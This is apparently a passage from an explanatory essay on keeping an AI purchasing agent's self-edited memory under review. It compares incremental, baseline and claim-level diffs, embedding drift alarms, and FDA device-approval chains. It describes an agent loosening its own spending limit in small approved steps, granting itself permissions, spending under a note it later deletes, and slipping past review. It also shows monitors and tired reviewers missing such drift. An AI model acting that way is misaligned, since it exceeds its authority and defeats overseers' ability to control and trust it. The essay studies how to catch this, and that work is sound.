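Judgments can also shift the other way. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies in which people sorted a long series of items whose mix changed along the way. In the first, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. When blue dots became rare, the students began to call purple dots blue. The same shift appeared in most of the later studies, even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to keep their standard constant.

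The last study is the closest to memory review. Participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals, ranging from very ethical to very unethical. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants. Those participants became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals than they had been at the start. Participants who saw the same mix throughout did not change how they judged ambiguous proposals.

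Every change to Tomas's limit loosened it, so I don't think he should draw the lesson this seems to suggest, that a reviewer who sees mostly harmless edits will become stricter and catch more drift. In the fifth study, which fits his case better, people grew less likely to call a dot blue as blue dots became more common. By analogy, a reviewer who sees many loosening edits might come to count fewer of them as loosening. But that study used only coloured dots, and nobody in it had to approve anything.

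Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image, observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, which is the opposite of what happened with the dots. A reviewer's search for one loosened rule among hundreds of harmless edits resembles both tasks, so it's hard to say which effect would be stronger.

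The result with the dots and proposals also needs more independent testing. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry on a website where researchers propose studies to replicate, lists it as still needing collaborators.

Even a reviewer who did become stricter might not catch cumulative drift, because a tighter limit on each edit still doesn't cap the total.

### Studies of people and models that review edits

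No published experiment seems to have had people or language models review the same series of memory, prompt or policy edits both one edit at a time and against a fixed baseline. That would be the most direct test of the argument for the baseline diff. The closest substitute comes from accounting.

Nelson, Smith and Palmrose (2005), in *The Effect of Quantitative Materiality Approach on Auditors' Adjustment Decisions*, gave auditors a summary of proposed corrections to a client's accounts. Some auditors saw it in a current-period format (the rollover approach) and others in a cumulative format (the iron curtain approach). The SEC later discussed both approaches in its bulletin. The researchers also varied the size of the error, how precisely it could be measured, how subjective it was, and how it affected income.

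Across these conditions, the auditors were more likely to require a correction under whichever approach made the error look more serious. This evidence is useful because auditors are professional reviewers and the two formats were the firm's own forms. The effect of the format suggests that people don't fully convert one view into the other in their heads, even when they know how.

It also suggests that a baseline diff won't always be stricter, because when a memory has moved back towards the baseline, the latest edit can look more serious than the total change. Nelson and colleagues recommended that auditors require a correction if the error is material under either approach, and the SEC staff took the same position in 2006.

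The experiment still leaves a large gap in the evidence for agent memory, because the cumulative format added up the numbers for the auditors, and a baseline diff can't add up changes to sentences.

Work on agents is closer to this subject but usually tests only one kind of review. *memorywire* (2026) describes a common message format for agent memory systems, with incremental review built in. When an agent proposes to save, delete or merge a memory, the system shows a person how the proposal differs from the current state and makes the change only if the person approves. By default, it doesn't ask for approval when a memory expires, so a rule with an expiry date could disappear without any reviewer seeing an edit. A baseline diff would show that the rule was gone.

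In *All-Mem* (2026), people checked a sample of edits that an automatic memory system had already accepted, judging whether each was valid and whether it was likely to harm later retrieval. One typical mistake was treating additional information as a replacement for older information. Because people judged each edit separately, the check couldn't show whether many valid edits had together changed something important.

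*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) tested whether language models could find outdated statements in a single snapshot of one software project's rules for coding agents. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found about half of the 47 real cases on average. Together, nine runs with three models found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but just 2 of the 5 that only the project's version history could reveal.

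Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense. A reader can see a contradiction in the current text but may need the earlier text to notice that a statement is out of date. The errors in this study were outdated facts, not changed goals, and the models were not choosing between an incremental diff and a baseline diff.

*Sports Agent* (2026) describes a self-improving data-analysis agent with two levels of automatic review. A separate model audits each proposed edit, and the system then runs the agent with and without that edit. Afterwards, it applies all the accepted edits together and compares the result with a baseline version on a full set of test questions. This combined test can catch edits that pass individually but do harm together, like the two sentences about renewals and routine purchases.

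However, the baseline in that system seems to be the version from the start of the current round. If so, the comparison covers all the edits in one round but not the drift over many rounds. The system also mainly measures the agent's performance, which can improve while the agent's limits get looser.

### Reviewers who have stopped reading

Tomas might also approve the twelfth rise because he no longer reads the edits. This would be approval fatigue, the habit of saying yes that people develop when they face too many requests, most of them harmless. It is easy to confuse with a shifted baseline or normalized deviance because he approves the edit in all three cases.

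Medicine has a well-known version of the problem. In a 2006 review of studies of computerized drug safety warnings, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since many of the warnings were unhelpful. But a clinician who has learned that most warnings are useless may click past an important one.

The three explanations make different predictions. If Tomas has lost track of the starting point, he should still reject a large rise that arrives all at once, but if he has stopped reading, he will approve even that.

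| Why the reviewer approves | One large loosening | The same change in small steps | The baseline diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has lost the starting point | Rejects it | Approves it | Notices the total change |
| Accepts departures that did no harm | Probably rejects it, because it has no precedent | Approves it | Sees the total but may think it justified |
| No longer reads | Approves it | Approves it | May approve it unread |

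A company could use the second column as a test by occasionally putting an obviously bad edit in the queue and checking whether the reviewer rejects it. Airport security systems similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If Tomas approves an edit that lets the agent spend without limit, neither kind of diff will solve his company's problem.

Fatigue also weakens baseline reviews, though perhaps not equally. Suppose an agent makes ten edits per working day, or about 2,500 a year. At 30 seconds each, Tomas would spend about 21 hours a year on incremental diffs. Reading a baseline diff of 200 changed lines every three months, at ten seconds per line, would take him a little over two hours a year. Fewer interruptions might help him concentrate, but he could still be skimming by line 150 and miss the loosened rule if it were on line 180.

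A baseline diff also shows old changes again, so Tomas would see the same new phone numbers and delivery times each quarter. He would learn to skip the familiar lines, and after a few quarters he would skip the spending limit too.

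## What a comparison with the baseline misses

Reading every line of a baseline diff helps Tomas only if the diff contains the change he needs to see. The fourth premise in the argument for the baseline diff is that it shows the total change. That is true of the text, but Tomas wants to know what the agent will do, and the agent can act quite differently even when the text matches the baseline.

### Edits made and undone between checks

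Suppose that on 3 April the agent writes in its memory that a hardware supplier "is pre-approved for any amount". The agent then spends $40,000 there over two weeks and deletes the note on 20 April while tidying up. When Tomas compares the memory with the baseline on 30 June, the note is in neither version, so the diff doesn't show it. An incremental diff would have shown it on the day the agent wrote it.

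By June the old versions of the file may be gone too. A log that keeps every edit solves this. *ChronoMem* (2026), a version-control system for agent memory, keeps an append-only log and full snapshots of the memory. It is designed to let a user restore an earlier state by describing it in plain language, but a reviewer could use the same log to see what happened between two checks. If a rule contains a number, a program could look up its highest value since the last check.

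Deleting the note doesn't cancel the orders, and other notes from those two weeks may prolong its effect, as Tallam's experiments suggested.

### Diffs that are too long to read

An agent that learns useful things adds a lot of text. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) cites research showing that coding agents' instruction files gain content and rarely lose any. This is partly because people respond to mistakes by adding rules. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites a survey in which 78% of developers said they had modified rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition.

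A baseline diff of such a file gets longer every month, even if nothing is wrong. Tomas could keep the rules in a separate file and read that file's diff first, so he would see any change to the spending limit right away. But he would miss "Renewals are routine" because it went into the notes on suppliers.

He could instead have a program highlight the lines that look important. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two small pilot studies of a tool for updating AI memory. The tool coloured items that might conflict with a new one, and this sometimes led people to ignore the unmarked items. Highlighting therefore helps only to the extent that the program picks the right lines.

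Consolidation causes a different problem. Suppose a dream regroups the 300 lines in a store by supplier instead of by date, and rewords them. A line diff against the baseline may then show 300 lines removed and 300 added, with the old spending limit on the first page and the new one on the ninth. The incremental diff for that edit is equally unreadable. Tomas could keep the rules in a read-only store that the dream doesn't process, but for everything else he would need a comparison that ignores wording and order.

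### When the rule stays the same

A rule's effect can change while its text stays the same. Suppose the approved memory contains the line "Ask Tomas before ordering from a new supplier", and another file defines a new supplier as one with no orders in the past year. The agent changes the definition to "a supplier that is not in the trade directory". The directory lists 3,000 companies, and the rule no longer applies to any of them. The baseline diff shows the new definition but not the rule that depends on it.

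Vaithilingam and colleagues built their tool for this situation. When someone adds or changes a statement, the tool searches the rest of the memory for statements the change might affect. In one example, the user tells a coding agent to combine all its commits (saved sets of changes) before sharing them, and the tool flags an existing rule to keep each commit focused on a single change.

The researchers compared the new tool with ChatGPT's Canvas editor in a study of 12 people, who each had to work new information into lists of 30 items. In 18 cases Canvas found no conflict, and in nine of those the participants accepted its answer without checking further. The new tool found more of the conflicts in the researchers' own benchmark than two simpler methods, but it also raised more false alarms than one of them. The study used GPT-4o, so current models would probably do better.

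The baseline may also be wrong from the start. If Tomas approved a limit of $5,000 when the company's policy was $500, later diffs would not reveal the error. If the agent then corrected the limit to $500, the diff would show the correction as a departure from the approved text.

The baseline may also have been correct at first and later become outdated. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small software projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another, as happens when a team changes its code but forgets to update the file. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project. Without extra guidance, the agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

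A diff against the baseline would have shown no changes to the files used in these runs. Claude Code mentioned the conflict with the file in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed it. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code over the documentation when the two conflicted, and to report any inconsistencies. This raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

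Following current practice when it conflicts with the written record works for descriptions, such as which version of a library a project uses. It works badly for permissions, because an agent that followed current practice instead of the written limit would turn every past violation into a new rule. Somebody has to check whether the descriptions are accurate and whether the rules match what the company wants.

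### Drift outside the stored text

The agent may not read its whole memory. Large stores usually have a retrieval step that selects the few records that seem relevant to the task, so a rule can be in the store but missing from the text the model receives.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a safety framework that could cause this by accident. It gives each record a relevance that falls with the time since the agent last used it:

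w = exp(−(time since last use / η)^κ)

Here η sets how quickly relevance falls, and κ sets the shape of the curve. The agent receives only records whose relevance is above a threshold. With η at 90 days, κ at 1 and a threshold of 0.3, the agent stops receiving a record after about 108 days without use. It would no longer receive a rule about year-end purchases by the time the rule mattered, even though the stored text still matched the baseline word for word.

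Tomas could guard against this by exempting rules from the decay, or by saving a list of what the agent retrieves for a few standard tasks and comparing that too. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) neutralizes a retrieved record and replays the task to find out whether the record affects what the agent does.

The cause can also lie outside memory. Suppose the memory contains the instruction "Create the order, then ask Tomas to confirm it." The ordering software used to save a new order as a draft, but after an update it submits the order immediately. The agent now spends money before asking, and comparing memory files will not show why.

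*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tested agents on changing tool servers, the programs that give an agent its tools. The changes caused Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to make more errors, apparently by disrupting workflows that had been stable. *Agent State Diff*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, lists the model version and sampling settings as other things that can change an agent's behaviour. The sensible remedy is to save the model version, system prompt and tool descriptions with the baseline and compare them at the same time.

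### Comparing claims instead of lines

A claim-level diff compares the claims and requirements in two versions. It extracts the rules and permissions from each version, matches those that concern the same thing, and labels each one as added, removed, weakened or strengthened.

Suppose a dream has rewritten all of Tomas's files. A claim-level diff against the baseline might look like this:

| Baseline | Current memory | Label |
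|---|---|---|
| Must ask before spending over $5,000 | Must ask before spending over $15,692 | Weakened |
| Must never share suppliers' prices | Should avoid sharing suppliers' prices | Weakened |
| Must keep invoices for one year | Must keep invoices for seven years | Strengthened |
| Must send Tomas a list of orders on Fridays | – | Removed |
| – | May make routine purchases without sign-off | Added |
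| – | Renewals count as routine purchases | Added |

Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, tested the extraction step on access rules for computer systems. For each sentence, a language model fills in a fixed template that records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. The template also records the rule's strength, so "must" and "should" stay distinct.

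The output was faithful to the original for 95.7% of 714 sentences. A second check turned each extracted rule back into an English sentence and asked a model whether the source stated it. This check flagged about a tenth of the sentences for human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. In the researchers' earlier system, checks on form alone caught only 9.2% of deliberately planted errors, such as a rule that opened a patient's whole record when the sentence allowed access only to an ID number.

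At these rates, a store with 200 rules would have about nine extraction errors before the second check and one or two after it. An error in only one version would look like a change in the rule or hide a real change, so the program should extract each unchanged sentence only once and use the result for both versions.

The template also has no place for priorities. A priority such as "Speed matters more than completeness" affects what the agent tries to achieve, but it isn't a permission, a prohibition or a duty. A claim-level diff for memory would need a separate category for aims.

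If the program fails to match two versions of a rule, the reviewer sees one rule removed and another added, and has to notice that the second is a looser form of the first. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) did this kind of matching on a large scale, using language models to extract requirements from proposed and final US government regulations and then pairing them. Across 6,954 cases, the final regulations kept 80,246 of the proposed requirements unchanged, modified 12,466, dropped 70,279 and added 71,857.

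Human reviewers checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps in the process and found 95% of them correct. Even so, some of the requirements counted as dropped or new may be pairs that the program failed to match.

Deciding whether a rule has become weaker can be hard. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of Chinese government directives and asked whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier one, or concerned something else. Two human experts agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 reached at most about 0.29 with the experts' labels, though a much smaller model trained on the task did as well as the experts.

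Broadening and narrowing were the hardest labels to assign, while reversals often contained an explicit phrase such as a repeal. When both experts chose among continuing, broadening and narrowing, they agreed in only 7 of 20 cases.

Government directives are longer and vaguer than most lines in an agent's memory, and models answer easier questions more accurately. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) made 68 edits to files describing agents' skills. Each edit clearly raised or lowered the agent's tendency to seek sensitive data, and GPT-5.4 identified the direction correctly every time. A small statistical model that the researchers trained for this one trait got 91.2% right, and its mistakes tended to be on edits with smaller effects.

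The total change from the baseline is usually larger than the last edit, so it should be easier to label, which is another reason to compare with the baseline. But the study covered only one trait, and its edits were written to be clear, which made the test easy.

The label also needs to describe the same thing each time, either the scope of the rule or what the agent may do. Exempting regular suppliers from the approval rule narrows the rule but lets the agent do more, so "narrower" would mislead a reviewer who cares about the agent's freedom to act.

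Parts of such a tool already exist. *TextReg* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to compare two versions of an instruction text rule by rule, with a separate category for changes that affect only style. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) uses a model to label changes to computer-security rules as broader, narrower, mixed or unclear. The last two labels are useful because they mean the model doesn't have to guess.

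No published study seems to have tested all three steps together on an agent's memory and an approved baseline. If each step were right for 95% of rules and the errors were independent, all three would be right for about 86%.

With only a list of changed claims, Tomas still has to connect "Renewals count as routine purchases" with "May make routine purchases without sign-off" himself. Habib and colleagues' system could make that connection for him, because it turns the claims into a graph in which a permission for a group covers everything in it. Renewals would go inside routine purchases and inherit the permission. One could then test both versions with the same request, such as renewing a $90,000 contract without sign-off, and see whether the answers differ.

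In the researchers' tests, the compiled rules gave the expected decision for all 390 requests. However, the software that makes the decisions can't evaluate conditions such as spending limits.

### Scoring drift with embeddings

It would be simpler to have one number for how far the memory has moved. Lam and colleagues include such a number in their framework, which they call SSGM (Stability and Safety Governed Memory). It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The drift score is

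δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

where E(M) is the embedding of the current memory, E(K) is the embedding of a reference record, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A score of 0 therefore means no measured drift.

In practice, the reference would be an unalterable log of what the agent observed, not a baseline that somebody approved. The score is meant to show whether the memory still reflects what happened. If a user told the agent that speed matters most, the log would contain that statement, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether anyone with authority had approved that priority.

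Lam and colleagues have not tested the framework. They offer three hypotheses for others to test and argue that regular reconciliation with the log keeps drift within a bound. They assume that each reconciliation removes all but a limited amount of error, and this assumption most needs testing. They also say that telling drift from a legitimate update, such as a user's change of address, is an unsolved problem.

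However, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a drift alarm in a working system that used the same formula and went off at scores above 0.4. The alarm caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning of an instruction. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to begin with "Administer". The similarity was 0.9608, so the drift score was about 0.04, a tenth of the alarm's threshold.

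The two instructions have nearly identical wording, and the score mostly measures wording. Negating a sentence can also leave the score high. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the negation scored as the smaller change.

The alarm did worst on edits that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity, the same kinds of edits that loosened Tomas's rules. Frias's test sets were small, and one model wrote them. Some other embedding models could tell reversals from harmless rewordings fairly well when both shared the same number of words with the original, but using the best of these models in the alarm didn't fix the problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that extra training helps embeddings handle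 negation, so the weakness may not be permanent.

A score for the whole memory can also miss one changed rule among hundreds of other lines. It might still be useful as a quick signal that someone has rewritten a lot of text, but a low score is no reason to skip the review.

### The full read

In a full read, the reviewer judges the current memory against the charter, without an earlier version for comparison. This is the only one of the four text reviews that can find a mistake already in the approved baseline, because the diffs leave out unchanged text. It can also catch two old sentences that are harmful only in combination.

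*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists conflicting instructions among the common faults in coding agents' configuration files. It quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules, and the company's advice to review the files periodically.

Checking every statement against every other takes 435 comparisons for a list of 30 statements and 19,900 for a list of 200. Vaithilingam and colleagues found that checking a single new statement by hand against one of their short lists could easily take ten minutes. Nobody will check a whole store this way, so in practice the reader compares each statement with the charter and hopes to notice the contradictions.

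The charter also limits what the reader can find. If it says that the agent "may make small purchases", limits of $5,000 and $15,692 might both pass, and only a comparison with the baseline would show that the limit had more than tripled. Removed rules are hard to find in a full read too. Nothing in the memory shows that the Friday list of orders was removed, so the reader will miss the removal unless the charter mentions the list.

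| Method | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental diff | When each edit came, and edits that the agent later undid | The total change |
| Baseline diff | The exact total change in wording since approval | Edits made and undone, and faults in unchanged text |
| Claim-level diff | Changed rules, even after a complete rewrite | Claims that the model misread or left out, and faults in unchanged rules |
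| Full read | Faults in the baseline itself, and text that is out of date | Removed rules, and gradual changes that still fit the charter |

All four methods examine only stored text. None of them would catch the ordering software that began to submit orders immediately, and they probably wouldn't catch the note about a user who likes to skim novels either. Catching these problems requires giving the agent a task and watching what it does.

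## Choosing the baseline, moving it, and combining both reviews

What a baseline diff shows depends on which version Tomas chose as the baseline and when he replaces it. He can make two opposite mistakes.

If Tomas never replaces the baseline, the diff fills up with legitimate changes. Suppose the store has 400 lines and the agent rewrites 20 of them each month, roughly at random. About 184 lines will differ from the baseline after one year, and about 337 after three. By then he is comparing most of the store with an old version that lists many suppliers the company no longer uses.

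Replacing a baseline with a newer approved snapshot is called re-baselining. If Tomas re-baselines at every review, he is again reviewing incremental diffs, but with larger steps. Suppose the company allows the limit to rise 10% above the baseline each month, and he re-baselines at the end of each month. Every rise passes, and the limit reaches the same $15,692 after twelve months. Now suppose the company also caps the limit at 25% above the original $5,000, which is $6,250. The first two rises would bring the limit to $5,500 and $6,050, but the third would bring it to $6,655, so the finance director would have to decide whether to allow it.

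Replacing the baseline less often slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If the 25% cap applies to a baseline that Tomas replaces every quarter, two of the three monthly rises pass each quarter, and the limit reaches $10,718 in a year. If he replaces it once a year, the limit can still grow to about nine times the original in ten years. In general, a cap of c on each baseline allows growth by a factor of up to (1 + c)ᴺ over N baselines.

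### Devices compared with earlier devices

US regulators have used a moving baseline for medical devices since 1976. Under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows, often without a clinical trial, that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device legally on the market. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device, and the chain can go back to products on sale before the 1976 law.

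A committee of the US National Academies found in 2011 that nobody had reviewed those oldest devices for safety or effectiveness. It concluded that clearing a new device by comparing it with them did not establish that the new device was safe or effective.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL hip implant back more than five decades and found 95 different devices in the chain. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

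The implant's history involved a combination of features as well as slow change. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) explain in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* that the ASR XL combined three characteristics from different predicates and reached patients without a clinical test of the combination. Tomas's two sentences about renewals and routine purchases caused trouble in much the same way.

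*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) examined all 77 surgical meshes, used to support weak tissue, that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh had just one direct predicate, and the direct predicates had been on the market for about 4.5 years on average. But the full chain behind the median mesh included 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors.

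Of the 74 meshes with a traceable ancestry, 12 descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for design or material flaws. The recalled meshes had been on sale for three to five years, long enough for other manufacturers to use them as predicates. The FDA lists only a device's immediate predicates, so a manufacturer could easily miss a recall three generations back.

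*The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* found even more such links among hip devices. Of 51 devices approved in the year from May 2019, 32 had a direct or indirect link to a predicate recalled for a design problem.

A link of this kind doesn't show that a device inherited the flaw. Only 34 of the 2,118 hip devices in that study (1.6%) had a design-related recall, yet 63% of the recent devices were connected to a recalled one. The 63% figure reflects how densely the network is connected more than how many of the new devices are faulty. Zargar and Carr also acknowledge that it is hard to tell how far a flaw passes from one device to the next.

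### What the FDA compares a changed device with

The FDA handles changes to a device already on the market differently. In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), a guidance document that is not legally binding and does not cover software, the FDA advises manufacturers to compare the changed device with the version described in its most recent 510(k) clearance, however many small changes they have made since. When those changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer should submit a new 510(k).

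This is a baseline diff with a threshold. A manufacturer making a tenth change after nine minor ones should compare the resulting device with the cleared version, not with the device as it stood after the ninth. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. When they submit a new 510(k), they should describe earlier changes that didn't need their own submission, if the first 510(k) would have covered those features. Reviewers then see the accumulated changes as well as the one that crossed the threshold.

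Once the FDA clears the changed device, that version becomes the new baseline. The rule limits drift between two clearances but not across a long series of them. It is still much safer than automatic re-baselining, because the baseline moves only after an outside reviewer has examined the accumulated change.

The guidance also treats widening a device's use differently from narrowing it. Relabelling a single-use device as reusable would probably require a new 510(k), while relabelling a reusable device as single-use probably would not, because the earlier review already covered the risks of a single use. By the same logic, Tomas could lower the spending limit to $4,000 without asking the finance director, who has already accepted a higher limit.

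The FDA also lets manufacturers agree on changes in advance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe final guidance on the "predetermined change control plan", which a manufacturer of an AI-enabled device can include in its application. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new submission for each one.

A memory baseline could contain approved ranges in the same way. The finance director might approve "$5,000, and up to $6,000 if suppliers' prices rise". A rise to $5,500 for that reason would stay within the approved range, and the baseline diff could put it at the bottom of the page. But the director has to write the range. If the agent may propose wider ranges and Tomas approves them one at a time, the ranges will drift just as the limit did.

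### The case for the 510(k) route

Defenders of the 510(k) route point to its record. *A Delicate Balance* (Hall, 2011), testimony to a US Senate committee, compares the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 with the number of 510(k) submissions. Hall counted 89 recalls against about 19,873 submissions, so about 99.55% of submissions had led to none. Only 43 of the recalls had causes that premarket review could have found, even in theory. Hall discloses that he advised a coalition with an interest in the 510(k) route.

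His figures leave out less serious recalls. According to data from the National Academies, 7.4% of devices cleared between 2003 and 2009 had at least one recall of any kind within five years. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* that manufacturers had recalled 6.2% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023, and that 0.3% had recalls of the most serious kind.

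*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 devices. Those that went through full premarket approval, the FDA's stricter route, had 2.7 times the hazard of a recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall compared with devices that took the less strict route. But the stricter route is for riskier devices, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of review works better.

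The National Academies committee also qualified its main conclusion. It said that the lack of a review does not mean a device is unsafe, and that long use in medical practice gives some confidence in such devices (Medical Xpress, 2011). The manufacturers' association AdvaMed, quoted in Health Imaging's *AdvaMed maintains opposition to IOM 510(k) report*, stressed that the committee had no evidence that the process was failing to assure safety and effectiveness.

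The system is also meant to produce some drift. Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the da Vinci Si surgical robot to a network of 50 devices in 15 product categories, including a surgical sponge. They call the gradual departure from earlier devices "predicate creep". They point out that innovation would be impossible if every new device had to be identical to an old one, and that their method identifies creep but does not show that it causes harm.

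They propose keeping the less demanding comparison for small changes and asking for more evidence at critical points, where a device differs markedly from its closest predicate in technology or use. An agent's memory also has to move away from its baseline to be useful. Its critical points would be edits that grant a new kind of permission, such as the first edit that lets the agent sign contracts. That edit should go to the finance director even if it changes only one line.

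### Pinned snapshots and approved changes

System administrators face the same choice when they watch for unexpected changes to files. Red Hat's *Viewing Snapshots and Changes* describes a tool that saves snapshots of the files on a server. An administrator can pin one snapshot as the baseline, which then becomes snapshot 0, and the tool compares every later snapshot with it. If no snapshot is pinned, the tool compares each one with the one before it.

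If somebody deletes a file, a rolling comparison lists the deletion once, while a pinned comparison lists it in every later snapshot. A pinned comparison also keeps listing an added file as new. This repetition is tedious if the change was intended, but it gives an administrator who missed the first report another chance to notice the change.

Even with a pinned baseline, an administrator who opens a changed file in the tool can still see the version just before it, the changed version and the incremental diff between them.

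Amazon Web Services gives similar advice for AI agents in *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*. It recommends storing approved baselines under version control and requiring documented sign-off before anyone changes a live agent's prompts or guardrails. It also recommends taking scheduled snapshots of the development, testing and live environments and comparing them. Amazon says this catches drift that builds up over months and that checks on single events miss. The guidance covers configurations rather than memory that an agent writes for itself.

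AWS advises an alert on any difference that an approved change doesn't explain. That works against unauthorised changes, but cumulative drift in memory can consist entirely of approved ones. Tomas approved all twelve rises in the spending limit, so a system with this rule would raise no alarm at $15,692. A baseline diff for memory therefore has to include approved changes.

### What to save, and who approves it

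A combined procedure starts with the baseline, which should include the whole memory store, the charter, any approved ranges, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the model version.

The agent's results on a few standard tasks are also worth saving. An opinion piece in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, suggests holding back a set of the agent's original tasks and repeatedly grading the agent on them. For the purchasing agent, one task could be a request to renew a $90,000 contract without sign-off. If the agent asked for permission in March and goes ahead in September, something has changed, even if nobody can find the change in the text. The author, a technology consultant and investor who sees a business opportunity in this kind of oversight, offers no test of the proposal.

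Someone should read the full snapshot against the charter before anyone approves it. Comparing a new version with an unchecked baseline can establish only that the new version is no worse than that baseline, as the 510(k) chains show.

Tomas can prepare the baseline, but the finance director should approve it. Tomas has no authority over large increases, and he would be judging his own decisions if he alone reviewed their total. In a small company where one person does both jobs, a colleague who has not followed the edits could at least read the baseline diff.

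The approved copy has to be kept where the agent cannot change it. In Claude Managed Agents, somebody could copy the memory into a second store and archive that store. According to Anthropic, archiving makes a store read-only, prevents anyone from attaching it to new sessions, and cannot be undone. But somebody with the right access can still delete an archived store, so the company should keep another copy outside the platform.

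The platform also provides a hash for each memory file, a short code computed from the file's content that changes if the content does. If the company saves the hashes with the baseline, a program can identify which files have changed without anyone opening them. A developer can also use hashes to protect approvals, by allowing an update only if the file's hash is the same as when the reviewer read it. Without this check, another session could rewrite the rule while Tomas was considering an edit, and his approval would then apply to a version he had not seen.

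The version history needs its own copy, because the platform may delete old versions after 30 days. A weekly export could fail three times in a row before any edit's record was at risk. A dream creates a new store and leaves the earlier versions in the old one. Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting the old store after switching to the new one. Archiving is safer, because deletion would remove the history of every rule from before the dream.

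### When to compare with the baseline

Tomas reviews goal-relevant edits as they arrive, and certain events also trigger a baseline diff. The settings below are examples, and no study seems to have tested which values work best.

| Trigger | Example setting | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | Every tenth goal-relevant edit | Many small steps in a busy period |
| Size of change | A figure more than 25% above the original, a new kind of permission, or a removed prohibition | A large step, or the small step that crosses the cap |
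| Elapsed time | Every three months | Changes that nobody recognised as goal-relevant |
| Consolidation | Before a dream's new store goes into use | Rules lost or reworded in a rewrite |
| New reviewer | On the first day | A starting point that the new reviewer doesn't know |

The triggers compensate for each other's weaknesses. A person or program has to decide which edits are goal-relevant, and "Renewals are routine" could easily be misclassified as irrelevant. A count of goal-relevant edits would then miss it, and so would a size threshold, but the three-month review would still include it because that review covers the whole store.

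Scheduling comparisons by time alone would not be enough either. An agent that makes thirty goal-relevant edits in a week could work under much looser rules for nearly three months before anyone compared them with the baseline. A company should also run the comparison after changing the agent's model or tools.

When the tenth edit triggers a review, a claim-level diff of the rules may be enough. But the three-month review should include every changed line, because its purpose is to find what the program missed.

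### Keeping two baselines

The company can ease the dilemma by keeping two baselines, the original that the finance director approved at the start and the latest approved one. It updates the second after each successful baseline review. Every review compares the rules with both.

The comparison with the latest approved baseline stays short because Tomas doesn't have to see a change again once he has accepted it, such as a supplier's new phone number. The comparison with the original covers only goal-relevant content, so it stays readable for longer. It still shows a loosened rule no matter how many times someone has approved the change.

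Suppose any change of more than 10% from the latest approved baseline goes to the finance director, as does any limit more than 25% above the original. If the latest approved limit is $6,050 and the agent proposes $6,655, the proposal goes to the director because it is 33% above the original, even though it is only 10% above the latest baseline.

Comparing with the latest approved baseline catches a different problem, the agent undoing a recent decision. Suppose the director lowers the limit to $4,000 after a bad order, and two months later the agent proposes $5,000 again. The proposal matches the original baseline but is 25% above the latest approved one. The SEC staff's advice to correct the accounts if either measure shows a material error applies here with little change.

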